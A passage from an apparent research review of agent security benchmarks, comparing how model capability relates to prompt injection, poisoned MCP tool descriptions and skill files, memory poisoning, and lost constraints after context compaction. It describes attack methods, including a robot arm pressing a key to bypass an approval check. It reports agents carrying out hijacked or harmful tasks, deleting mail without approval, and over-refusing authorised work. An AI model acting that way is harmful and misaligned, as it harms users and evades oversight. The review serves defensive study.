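| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.5% | 0.300 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.9% | 0.341 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5% | 0.557 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27.2% | 0.689 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.0% | 0.789 | 0.94 |

By this estimate, the two large Qwen models each carried out about 95% of the harmful steps once they had accepted a task, so their scores differ only because one refused more often. The smaller Qwen3-32B went nearly as far, and it had the worst score of all eight models because it refused least. The word "magnifier" is therefore too strong for these results. They show that capable models can have very different refusal rates, and that a model that refuses few tasks does a great deal of harm whether it is large or fairly small.

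Within model families, there is some sign that more capable models carry out modestly more of the harmful steps. In tasks they did not refuse, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out more of these steps than Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.92 compared with 0.81), and GPT-5 did slightly more than GPT-5-Mini. The GPT-5 estimates are too high because they include harm done before the model stopped partway through a task.

The two GPT-5 models often began a task, noticed the problem and refused to continue. GPT-5 did this in 57.1% of tasks, while six of the eight models did so in less than 6%. The GPT-5 models also had the lowest harm scores. An agent that can recognise a harmful task halfway through limits the damage from a mistaken start, and this ability seems likely to improve with capability. But recognising harm did not always lead a model to refuse. When asked beforehand whether a task might be harmful, the models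 put the probability above 99%, and many then carried out the task anyway.

Ma and colleagues also found that some agents refused more often when tasks had more steps. They suggest that these agents had failed to plan the task and that the failure looked like a refusal, much as unfinished attacks made weak agents look safe in AgentDojo. But when they gave the agents the right tool for each step, which removes most of the planning, every model refused more often. Refusals should have fallen if many of them had been planning failures. The name of the tool may have made the harmful purpose more obvious, or planning may have distracted the agents from judging the request.

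The share of harmful steps is still a crude measure of severity. Sending an attacker one address counts the same as sending the whole customer database if each takes one step. The score is closer to a completion rate than to a measure of lost money or data, so deployers have to estimate the damage from what their agent can access.

### Agents that control a robot arm

When an agent controls a machine, a successful attack can cause physical harm. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested three OpenAI models that controlled a robot arm by writing code in OpenAI's Codex harness. The 36 simulated tasks included explicit requests for harm, injections in emails and software updates, and innocent requests that were dangerous in the circumstances, such as wiping a power strip with a wet cloth.

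| Model | Innocent request, hidden danger | User asks for harm | Injection | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 70.6% | 50.0% | 90.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 76.5% | 62.5% | 81.8% | 75.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 94.1% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 85.7% | 81.8% | 91.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 82.4% | 71.4% | 81.8% | 80.0% |

No model refused a task or asked for confirmation, so harmful outcomes were avoided only when an attempt failed. With more reasoning effort, Astra failed less often and reached more unsafe outcomes. The model and harness stayed the same, so this is fairly clean evidence that better performance raises the completion rate when nothing reduces compliance.

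We can learn much less from it about hijacking. The percentages imply 11 injection tasks, and attacks succeeded on nine or ten of them in every row. Extra reasoning effort made no visible difference, partly because attacks already succeeded on most tasks at the lowest setting. Sun and Zhang conclude that more capable models reached unsafe states more often, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and Astra at low and medium effort had a lower overall rate than the other two models.

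The injection tasks do show new kinds of damage. In one, the agent reads an email with the false claim that a joint of the arm can turn only 40 degrees, and it changes the limit in the configuration file from 320 to 40. The arm then works badly in every later session until someone finds the change. In another, the agent uses the arm to press Enter on a keyboard while the screen shows a prompt to install malicious software. The harness would normally require the user's approval for such a step in software, but a physical key press bypasses that check.

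Sun and Zhang also ran five tasks once each on a real robot arm, and the arm caused the harm in all five. In one, it rubbed a bare memory module with a wet tissue. None of the tasks involved an injection, so they show that the simulated failures can happen on real equipment but don't measure the risk of hijacking.

### The part played by authority

Whoever deploys a model sets its permissions. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale of autonomy that runs from systems that only make recommendations, through copilots and agents that need approval at critical points, to agents that plan and act with almost no human involvement. The same model can be used at either end of the scale. Shahriar and colleagues also found that agents built for offensive security work tend to be more autonomous than defensive ones, which often have to wait for a person's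 approval. A more capable model therefore doesn't automatically get more authority, and organisations sometimes limit that authority where mistakes would be serious.

Tests of Operator show how much an agent's authority can matter when the model stays the same. Operator normally asks the user to confirm critical actions and raises an alert when it detects a possible injection. Liao and colleagues tested it with an attentive user who always stopped an attack when asked, and with an inattentive user who let everything proceed. The ASR was 7.6% with the attentive user and 30.9% with the inattentive one in the main tests, and 10% and 42% in the 50 whole tasks. A real person would fall somewhere between these two extremes.

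Better models may make users less attentive. If an assistant has handled hundreds of messages correctly, its user has less reason to read the next request for confirmation, and Seip and colleagues warn that repeated requests already lead people to approve without checking. The user may also give shorter instructions, such as "set up this project for me", where a weaker assistant would need to be told which program to install and where to find it. Vague instructions leave the agent to learn more from the page, which contains the attacker's text. Liao and colleagues found that more specific instructions and tasks needing less autonomy reduced the attack success rate, and Seip and colleagues found that their unprotected agents were most vulnerable when the user's instructions were generic. Delegating more to a capable agent could therefore make a hijack more likely as well as more severe.

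A moderate change in use can cancel the benefit of an upgrade. In the whole-task tests, the ASR fell from 83% for Opus 4.5 to 50% for Opus 4.6. If the same proportional improvement held in a deployment, expected harm would return to its old level once exposures multiplied by severity had risen by about 65%. A user who let the new model read twice as many messages would exceed that threshold, even with no new permissions. Also giving the model access to the finance folder would push the increase much further past it.

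None of these studies recorded how users changed an agent's permissions after an upgrade, so the size of this effect in practice is uncertain. Measuring it would require following the same users before and for some time after the upgrade, and recording how long the agent worked without interruption, how often users approved actions unchanged, and which accounts they connected. Comparing different users would be less useful, because people who choose the newest model may already delegate the most.

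### Evidence that would count against the claim

The claim that damage grows with capability combines two empirical claims, one about models and one about the people who deploy them, and different evidence could refute each.

For models, the best test would hold permissions fixed and look only at runs in which the agent had started on the attacker's task. The claim would be wrong if more capable agents finished no more of these attacks than less capable ones, or if they more often noticed the problem partway through and stopped. GPT-5's behaviour in Ma and colleagues' tests is some evidence for the second possibility. The test would need difficult attacks, such as stealing a file in several steps, because today's agents finish nearly all the simple ones, which leaves little room for differences between them. It would also need to report how often agents start on the attacker's task, because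 a fall in ASR alone could mean either that attackers hijack the agent less often or that the agent completes less of the attack once hijacked.

A steep enough fall in the hijack rate would make the claim about models unimportant even if true. When an agent already completes a simple attack every time it is hijacked, the completion rate cannot rise, so any further fall in the hijack rate reduces the damage proportionally. Opus 5's ten clean results hint at a steep fall, but only for a fixed set of attacks and with Anthropic's safeguards switched on.

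Evidence that users upgrade the model but leave the agent's permissions, workload and approval settings unchanged would count against the claim that more capable agents are given more authority in deployment. Companies that require approval for every payment may already work this way. In those systems, wider authority would not offset the benefit of a lower hijack rate, and a more capable model would be safer as long as its hijack rate had fallen by more than its rate of completing the attacker's task once hijacked had risen.

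## Tool descriptions and skill files as a way in

Most of the attacks so far reached the agent through emails, web pages and other content that has no authority over it. An agent also reads text that it is supposed to follow, such as descriptions of its tools and files that explain how to do a particular job. If an attacker writes some of that text, a model that is better at following instructions could be more vulnerable. Several studies of older models found signs of this, but the results for newer models are much more mixed.

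### How an agent learns what its tools do

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a standard way to connect agents to tools. A user who wants the email assistant to manage a calendar can install an MCP server, a program that provides calendar tools. At the start of a session, the harness requests a list of tools from each server, with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. The harness adds these lists to the model's context, and the model uses them to decide which tool to call and what inputs to give it.

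In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in tool descriptions or skill files. Suppose an attacker supplies the assistant's calendar server, and one tool's description includes a rule that every outgoing email must be copied to a certain address for record-keeping. When the user asks the assistant to send a price list to a supplier, the assistant copies in the attacker. It does this with the legitimate email tool and never calls the calendar tool, so restricting what the calendar tool can do would not prevent the attack.

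The attacker first has to get the user to install the server, which is harder than sending an email. But the poisoned description then enters the context in every session, so the agent is exposed to it regardless of which messages it opens.

Skills work in a similar way. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent uses for a job such as editing presentations. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent at first sees only each skill's name, location and short description, and opens the full instructions when it decides the skill is relevant. Third parties write many of these skills, and users rarely check them closely.

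Agents follow skills because skills make them better at their work. On a benchmark that Vals AI runs, adding skills raised models' accuracy by an average of 14.5 percentage points. This usefulness makes attacks through skill files harder to defend against than attacks through web pages. After instruction-hierarchy training, a model can disregard every command in a web page, but a skill file consists almost entirely of commands, and the model has to work out which are appropriate.

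### The studies that found inverse scaling

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, built 1,348 test cases from 353 tools on 45 real MCP servers. Each case combined a harmless user request with a poisoned tool description. An attack counted as successful if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the attacker's action, regardless of the call's effects. Across 20 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the mean attack success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases.

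Attack success depended heavily on the wording of the tool description. Effective descriptions gave a condition, an action and a plausible reason, such as telling the model to read a private key before any file operation as a security check. Injections moved from an older benchmark into tool descriptions had an ASR of 0.1% against one model, compared with 41.8% for the purpose-built attacks. The older injections specified an action but not when to take it. A model can therefore appear safe against malicious tool descriptions because the attacks used to test it were written for a different channel.

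Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable. They based this partly on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which come in several sizes and can run with or without reasoning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *MCP-ITP*, using automated attacks. In their method, one model drafts a poisoned tool description, a second tests it on sample requests, and a third checks whether it looks malicious. The first model then uses the results to improve the draft.

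In the table, the results for hand-written attacks cover all of MCPTox, while those for automated attacks cover only cases in which the agent should call a different tool without using the poisoned one.

| Qwen3 model | Hand-written, no reasoning | Hand-written, reasoning | Automated, no reasoning | Automated, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 14.0% | 41.8% | 7.4% | 40.5% |
| 14B | 5.1% | 27.1% | not tested | not tested |
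| 32B | 23.7% | 58.5% | 28.8% | 69.9% |
| 235B | 17.2% | 50.6% | 16.5% | 45.3% |

Turning on reasoning, with the weights unchanged, raised the attack success rate by between 22 and 41 percentage points at every model size. Bazinska and colleagues found the opposite for most models in b3, where attacks also came through other channels.

The effect of size is much less regular. The largest model was more vulnerable than the smallest in every column, but the 14B model was less vulnerable than the 8B, and the 235B was less vulnerable than the 32B. Li and colleagues refined their attacks against Qwen3-32B, which might have raised its ASR. But Qwen3-32B was also the most vulnerable Qwen3 model when they refined the attacks against o1-mini instead, so the choice of test model does not explain the pattern.

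Comparisons across developers give even less support for a trend. In MCPTox, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an attack success rate of 34.3%, while the much weaker GPT-4o mini had 61.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest models, had a rate of only 14.9% in MCPTox but the highest of all in MCP-ITP, at 84.2%. Better attacks explain only part of this difference, because on the same kind of hand-written attack, its rate was between 1% and 7% in MCPTox and 48.2% in MCP-ITP. Since two closely related tests disagree this much, GPT-3.5 Turbo's results can't be used as evidence that weak models are safe.

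In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran 32 test cases five times each on eight models and checked the sandbox for effects such as a new file or a network request. They report that the five most capable models carried out the attack in more than 89% of runs. GPT-4o had the highest attack success rate, at 99.7%, and Qwen3-32B had the lowest, at 72.3%.

These results are better evidence of widespread vulnerability than of inverse scaling. The researchers did not rank the models by a capability score, and the five they call most capable are also the five with the highest attack success rates. GPT-4o is older than Gemini 2.5 Pro and scores lower on most capability benchmarks, yet it was slightly more vulnerable.

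Liu and colleagues call their explanation the "Paradox of Capability". A capable model carries out everything in the description, while a weaker one may be too incompetent to carry out the attack, as probably happened in AgentDojo. Their example is Qwen3-32B, which carried out only 15% of the attacks that involved running commands. But incompetence is unlikely to be the whole reason, because Qwen3-32B completed 99% of the users' requests in those tests. It also carried out 96% of the attacks that misused files, compared with about 65% for the two Claude models.

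Attacks also succeeded more often when they poisoned the description of an existing tool (95.2%) than when they added a new tool with a poisoned description (82.8%). A user who checks a server only when installing it would miss later changes to its tool descriptions.

### Newer models and real tool calls

The early studies covered few models from 2026. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, July 2026) tested 18 models, including several recent ones, in 12 frameworks (software libraries for building agents). Most of its 45 attack scenarios tried to make the agent send a planted secret to a server that recorded incoming requests. The agents made real tool calls, though about half the successful attacks used the attacker's own tools, which only simulated sending data.

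The overall attack success rate was 22.9%, but it varied widely by model. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest rate and was vulnerable in 2 of 465 runs (0.4%), compared with 8 of 530 (1.5%) for Claude Opus 4.8 and 245 of 493 (49.7%) for Amazon Nova Pro. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 17 times. In MCPTox, by contrast, hardly any model had recognised the attack.

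Comparisons within developers show that a newer or larger model can be either safer or more vulnerable.

| Change | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 5 (newer) | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Large 2 to Mistral Large 3 (newer) | 21.6% | 43.7% |
| Ministral 3 14B to Mistral Large 3 (larger) | 34.3% | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout to Llama 4 Maverick (larger) | 28.1% | 44.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (larger) | 12.5% | 14.5% |

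The larger model was more vulnerable in all three size comparisons, although the difference between the two Claude models is small enough to be noise. Comparisons between generations gave opposite results. Upgrading from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5 would have removed most of this vulnerability, while upgrading from Mistral Large 2 to Mistral Large 3 would have doubled it.

Some low rates probably don't reflect resistance. DeepSeek-R1 had an ASR of 3.6%, compared with 70.9% in MCPTox. Its ASR was identical in nine of the frameworks, as was Gemma 3's, while the typical model's varied by about ten percentage points. One would expect this if these two models rarely used their tools. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often the agents completed ordinary tasks without an attack, so we cannot check. The refusals make this explanation much less likely for Opus 4.8.

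None of the 12 frameworks included an intentional defence against poisoned tool descriptions. In nine of them, the attack success rate was between 23.4% and 26.1%. Two had lower rates by accident. Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked attacks that imitated a legitimate tool. AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed.

Shaikh and Montaruli also reported the problem to the organisations behind LangChain, AutoGen, Haystack and the MCP software kit, all of which rejected the reports. LangChain's developers replied that their library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Others expected users to install only servers they trust. The researchers' simple scanner caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, so a basic check in the frameworks would have helped but missed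 more than half the attacks.

Even a robust model can't detect every attack in this channel. The WebMCP protocol lets a website offer tools directly to a visiting agent, and a malicious script on the page can alter them. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a script add a tool with a misleading description, and agents sent data to the attacker in 78% of runs with GPT-5.4, 38% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 62% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the script instead registered a malicious tool under a legitimate tool's name before the session began, the attack succeeded every time against all three models, because the agent saw only the malicious version and had nothing to compare it with.

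Opus 4.6 resisted most of the misleading descriptions better than the other models did. It never followed an instruction placed inside a 1,200-word description full of references to compliance standards. But in a supplementary test where the attacker merely labelled the malicious tool as read-only, Opus 4.6 called it every time, while GPT-5.4 called it 60% of the time.

### When the same instruction can be right or wrong

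Skill-Inject, a benchmark published by Schmotz and colleagues in February 2026, contains 202 pairs of injections and user tasks across 23 skills. Some injections are obviously harmful, such as instructions to encrypt the user's files and send the password to a stranger, and an agent should never carry them out. Others are contextual, meaning they could be legitimate or malicious depending on the circumstances.

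In one context-dependent case, a skill for editing presentations includes an instruction to upload a copy of every changed file to a central server. This is a sensible backup if the company runs the server, but it lets an attacker steal the company's documents if the attacker runs it. The wording does not show who runs the server, so a more capable model cannot tell whether the upload is safe by reading more carefully and needs information about what the company allows.

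The researchers therefore ran each contextual case with a system prompt policy that authorised the action, with one that prohibited it, and with no policy. They tested each model in its developer's coding harness and used a language model to judge whether the agent had carried out the injection.

| Model | Contextual, authorised | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, prohibited | Obviously harmful |
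|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 74.8% | 57.6% | 45.3% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 53.2% | 59.7% | 25.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.6% | 30.2% | 6.5% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.3% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 42.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.9% | 32.4% | 24.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.4% | 26.6% | 7.2% | 15.9% |

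No agent came close to the ideal scores of 100% in the first column and 0% in the third and fourth. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini made the most use of the policies, but the difference between its first and third columns is only about 30 percentage points. Opus 4.5 carried out authorised actions less often than prohibited ones, and it sometimes treated the authorising policy as part of an attack. Its low ASR therefore came partly from a general tendency to reject instructions, which would also stop it doing legitimate work.

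The paper's main text reports three newer Codex models above 65% with no policy, but its detailed results list them between 57.6% and 64.7%. On the obviously harmful injections, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini did exceed 65%, which is more serious because no policy could justify those actions.

Vulnerability to injection had no consistent relationship with model capability. Gemini 3 Pro was less vulnerable than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash to both kinds of injection. Among the Claude models, the smallest, Haiku 4.5, had the lowest attack success rates, and the mid-sized one had the highest. With no policy, Haiku 4.5 completed only 64.8% of the users' tasks, compared with 96.1% for Opus 4.5, so some of its apparent safety may have come from doing less. GPT-4, an older model, had a low attack success rate because many skill files were too long for it to process.

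Putting the harmful action in a script that the skill file refers to raised the average attack success rate for contextual injections from 53.8% to 71.8%, often because the agent ran the script without reading it first. Checking each skill separately would also miss skills that are harmless individually but harmful in combination.

### Better instruction-following or missing training?

The early results have two possible explanations. More capable models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, or developers may not yet have trained them to resist attacks through tool descriptions and skill files, so nothing offset that skill. If the first explanation were sufficient, the most capable models of 2026 should be among the most vulnerable, but Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are not.

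The reasoning results for Qwen3 are the best evidence for the first explanation, because reasoning changed while the weights did not. Better use of skills can also expose an agent to more attacks, as better navigation did in the computer-use tests. *SkillHarm* (2026) reports that many attacks failed because the agent never opened the poisoned file. Counting only runs in which the agent engaged with that file raised the ASR by up to 32.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, which had the lowest overall rate in the study.

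Other results favour the second explanation. GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 for coding, carried out obviously harmful injections more than twice as often as GPT-5.2. Such a large difference between closely related models is more likely to come from how OpenAI trained them than from how capable they are. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that models that resisted all 140 hand-written attacks in a browser were vulnerable to malicious skill files. The best skill attack succeeded in all 40 attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

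That comparison doesn't prove that training was missing. A model has more reason to follow a skill file than a web page, so skill files might be more dangerous even after equal training. The results for Sonnet 4.6 also depended heavily on the attack. Of three attacks tried 40 times each, one worked every time and the other two never worked. A small set of attacks could easily have made the model look completely secure or completely vulnerable.

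The two explanations are compatible, because training can lower the hijack rate while capability raises the completion rate. Inverse scaling would then be most likely among models with little training against these attacks, and would weaken or reverse among models with more. The results for Mistral, Llama and the newest Claude models fit this account. But Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how much each developer had trained its models against tool poisoning, and inferring it from the attack success rates would be circular.

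Inverse scaling, where more capable models are more vulnerable, no longer holds as a general rule for attacks through tool descriptions. It still appears within some developers' model ranges, so an upgrade can make this part of the system less safe. The evidence on skill files never showed a clear trend in either direction.

The low rates for the newest models also need testing against attackers who adapt. Shaikh and Montaruli used the same scenarios for every model and based them on published techniques, which some developers may have included in training. Skill attacks have already improved. In Skill-Inject's original tests, GPT-5.2 carried out 18% of the obviously harmful injections and 30% of the contextual ones. *SkillSecurer* (2026) reports that a later attack, POISE, succeeded 89% of the time against the same model on 25 of the benchmark's tasks. Those tasks may have been easier to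 attack than the rest, but a gap this large suggests that a determined attacker could achieve much higher rates than the original tests found.

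## Persistent memory

The model has even more reason to trust an agent's long-term memory than skill files, because the memory contains the agent's own notes rather than other people's instructions. Suppose the email assistant reads an attacker's message falsely claiming that a supplier has changed bank accounts. Without long-term memory, the claim can affect only the current task. If the assistant saves the claim, every later payment to that supplier may go to the attacker, long after the message has left the context.

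Memory works in a cycle of four steps. The agent writes something down, the memory system stores it (often after summarising it or merging it with other records), the system retrieves it for a later task, and the agent acts on it. A more capable model may refuse to save a suspicious claim, or ignore a bad record when it is retrieved. It may also save more, retrieve more relevant records and follow them more closely, as users want it to.

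### How false records get in

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which agents write to memory. An agent may save something because a text contains an instruction to do so, because its system prompt has a standing rule to save whatever seems relevant, because it has to summarise a long conversation, or because it turns a finished task into a reusable procedure. Only the first channel depends on an explicit command, which a model might recognise as an attack.

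They also list nine structural weaknesses that make these channels exploitable. Only two are in the model, which can confuse instructions with data and one source with another. Two are in the prompts, which give vague rules about what to save and don't ask for summaries to distinguish between sources. The other five are in the architecture. For example, nothing checks a record before the system saves it, and an outsider can trigger a summary by sending enough text. A better model could reduce the first two weaknesses and might make up for a vague rule, but it can't add a check that the architecture lacks.

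The MPBench benchmark has 3,240 attacks, which were run on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so differences in their results come from how they handle memory.

| | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that wrote the attacker's instruction to memory | 34.3% | 66.7% |
| Of those, share that influenced a later session | 17.4% | 64.7% |
| Implied share that did both | about 5% | about 43% |

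The last row is the product of the two rates within each class of attack, averaged across classes. HERMES saves material more freely than OpenClaw and summarises sooner. It also loads its saved memory into every new session, while OpenClaw retrieves a record only when the agent calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents designed to write and retrieve more aggressively are easier to exploit. The eightfold gap is large for two agents using the same model, but they differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show which feature matters most.

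"Aggressive" here describes the agent's design, not its model's capability. The finding still matters for upgrades, because developers choose such designs to make agents better at long tasks. A more capable model might also find more things worth saving under a vague rule, but MPBench can't test this with only one model.

Some attacks are hard to detect from their text alone. In one, a network document states that re-entering Wi-Fi credentials at a certain web address is standard procedure. The text contains no command and reads like any other office policy, so a more capable model would still have to check the address against another source, much as it would with Skill-Inject's contextual instructions. HERMES saved false facts of this kind in 64.5% of cases and OpenClaw in 8.3%.

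### Retrieving a record and acting on it

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measures the later steps of the cycle separately. The researchers joined AgentDojo's office tasks into 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions, in which only memory carried context from one session to the next. The attacker's text appeared once, in a tool result in the first session. The researchers recorded whether the memory system stored the text, how often it retrieved the text for later tasks, and how often the agent carried out the attacker's goal in those tasks. They tested four models with five memory systems.

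Models rarely refused at the writing step. In four of the memory systems, some version of the attacker's text reached memory in more than 95% of runs with every model. The exception was Mem0, which stores only short facts that a model extracts from each session. Some version of the text reached Mem0's memory in 71% of runs with GPT-5.4-mini, 77% with GPT-5.6 Luna, 91% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 94% with GLM-5.3-Flash. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model and ran without reasoning, so its lower figure may reflect less thorough extraction rather than better recognition of the attack.

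Retrieval depended mainly on the memory system. A-MEM and Memora, which can return much of the original session, retrieved the attacker's text for 90% to 98% of later tasks, whichever model they used. Graphiti, which returns facts about how people and things are related, retrieved it for 19% to 38%.

In Letta, which keeps part of its memory permanently in the model's context, the models differed most in what they did with a retrieved record.

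| Model | Later tasks for which Letta retrieved the attacker's text | Later tasks in which the agent carried out the attack | Second column ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.21% | 46.26% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95.49% | 35.26% | 37% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% | 15.09% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 81.81% | 4.94% | 6% |

With GLM, the attacker's text was present in every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15.09% of them. The text came back less often with Luna but did three times as much damage. An audit that only searched memory for poisoned records would have wrongly ranked GLM as the less safe of the two models.

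How well an agent resists an injection when it first reads it is also a poor predictor of how well it resists the same text once it is in memory. The table compares GPT-5.4-mini with the newer Luna.

| Memory system | First session, GPT-5.4-mini | First session, Luna | Later tasks, GPT-5.4-mini | Later tasks, Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 51.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 50.5% | 4.3% | 0.3% | 9.3% |
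| Letta | 48.4% | 25.8% | 4.9% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 64.5% | 9.7% | 2.0% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 72.0% | 24.7% | 48.7% | 29.8% |

Averaged over the five systems, Luna carried out the attack less than a third as often as GPT-5.4-mini in the first session but nearly twice as often in later tasks. One plausible reason is that the attack text first arrives in a tool result, which developers train models to distrust. In later tasks it arrives as memory attached to the user's request, which that training may not cover. An upgrade tested only with ordinary injections could then look safer while making poisoned memory more dangerous.

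Yang and colleagues tuned the attack texts to affect Luna's later tasks, which seriously weakens the comparison with GPT-5.4-mini. They also ran untuned attacks, but only on Luna. In three of the five systems, the untuned attacks still affected a larger share of Luna's later tasks than the tuned attacks did of GPT-5.4-mini's (in Letta, for example, 15.3% compared with 4.9%). Tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, unless text tuned to Luna works worse on other models than untuned text does. The two models also used different reasoning settings. Each model both ran the agent and processed its memory, so the results can't show which role made the difference.

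Acting on a bad record can also produce more bad records. When an agent carries out the attacker's instruction, the memory system saves that session too, which makes the action look like an established practice. For Luna with Letta, copies made after the first session appeared in 23% of poisoned retrievals with the plain text and 54% with the tuned text. A model that follows its memory more closely will probably leave more of these copies. Some malicious text persists in a similar way because it causes agents to write it into their configuration files.

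### Ten models on the same poisoned records

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases. Each case plants false information in memory and later sets a task that should make the model retrieve it. The researchers measured how often the models gave the answer the attacker wanted, and how often they answered correctly without the false record.

With no defences, the rate at which the attacker's version won ranged from 54.7% for GPT-4o to 66.9% for GPT-5, a much more capable model from the same developer. DeepSeek-V3 was also more vulnerable than the small DeepSeek-V2-Lite (65.4% compared with 57.0%). The rate was 63.6% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 61.4% for the 32-billion-parameter version, a difference within the variation between repeated runs.

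Accuracy without the false record roughly measures capability on these tasks. Across the ten models, its correlation with the attack success rate is about 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.35 to 0.81. The positive correlation suggests that more capable models are more vulnerable, but ten models are too few to establish this. The study offers no evidence that capability protects memory, at least for models from 2025 and earlier.

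The kind of record mattered more than the choice of model. Gao and colleagues divided the attacks into three types:

- A single false statement, such as a new web address for a company's software, succeeded 45% of the time on average.
- A claim split across several statements that are each harmless alone succeeded 52% of the time.
- An instruction that applies only in certain circumstances, such as copying an outside address into the month-end financial report, succeeded 77% of the time.

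A consistency check on writes to memory cut these rates to 5%, 23% and 28%. The check worked best where the harm was visible in one record. A more capable judge model would have the same difficulty with claims split across records, since it would need to examine the pieces together. Some of the false records also arrived through the user's own channel, which a good assistant would normally believe.

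### Risk that grows with ordinary use

Memory can also cause harm when nobody has tampered with it. An assistant at a medical practice might save notes about one diabetic patient and later include them in a reply to another. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such errors become more common as history accumulates. They froze an office assistant's memory after different amounts of harmless correspondence and gave the assistant the same 40 requests each time, so changes in the incoming mail could not affect the result. They counted an error only if the same model avoided it without memory.

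On two invented streams of correspondence, the error rate rose to between 30% and 50% for memory designs that search widely through old material. The rate stayed mostly between 10% and 20% for a design that kept only recent exchanges. Most of the increase remained when the correspondence was shuffled, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order.

The absolute rates are too high to apply to real offices. The researchers used requests that had already caused errors in a pilot run, though randomly chosen requests showed the same rise at a lower level. Human reviewers confirmed only 81 of the 161 sampled errors that the automated judge had attributed to memory. The judge's mistakes did not depend on how much history the assistant had, so they inflate the rates but probably don't explain the rise.

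These office tests compared memory designs, so they can't show whether a stronger model would help. Al-Tawaha and colleagues did vary the model. They gave coding assistants 20 routine tasks in which following a saved note could expose a planted password, and filled the rest of memory with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated work. The share of tasks that exposed a password rose with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform. It rose least for Claude Opus 4.6 and most for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. No agent flagged the problem.

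This suggests that a stronger model slows the growth without stopping it. But with 20 tasks, each one accounts for five percentage points. The platform also mattered, as GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on SecLaw, a difference of four tasks.

A long history can make deliberate poisoning less effective. When Yang and colleagues filled memory with about 50 ordinary conversations before the attack, Luna acted on the attacker's text in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. Other records competed with the poisoned one for retrieval. With Memora, however, the attack still succeeded in at least one later task in 45% of runs. Even so, a test on an empty memory will tend to overstate the risk from an attacker and understate the risk from accidental mixing.

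### Instructions lost in a summary

An agent can also lose a user's constraints from its short-term memory. When the text of a long task approaches the model's limit, the harness replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary usually preserves the goal and the progress so far, but it may omit a condition such as "don't delete anything until I confirm". Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, classify this as a risk that needs no attacker, and cite a reported incident in which an agent took destructive actions after compaction had removed its user's constraints.

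In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the problem with an agent that suggested emails to delete. The user had told it not to act until instructed. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted mail without approval in 30 of them. The compaction summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted mail without approval in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the instruction survived.

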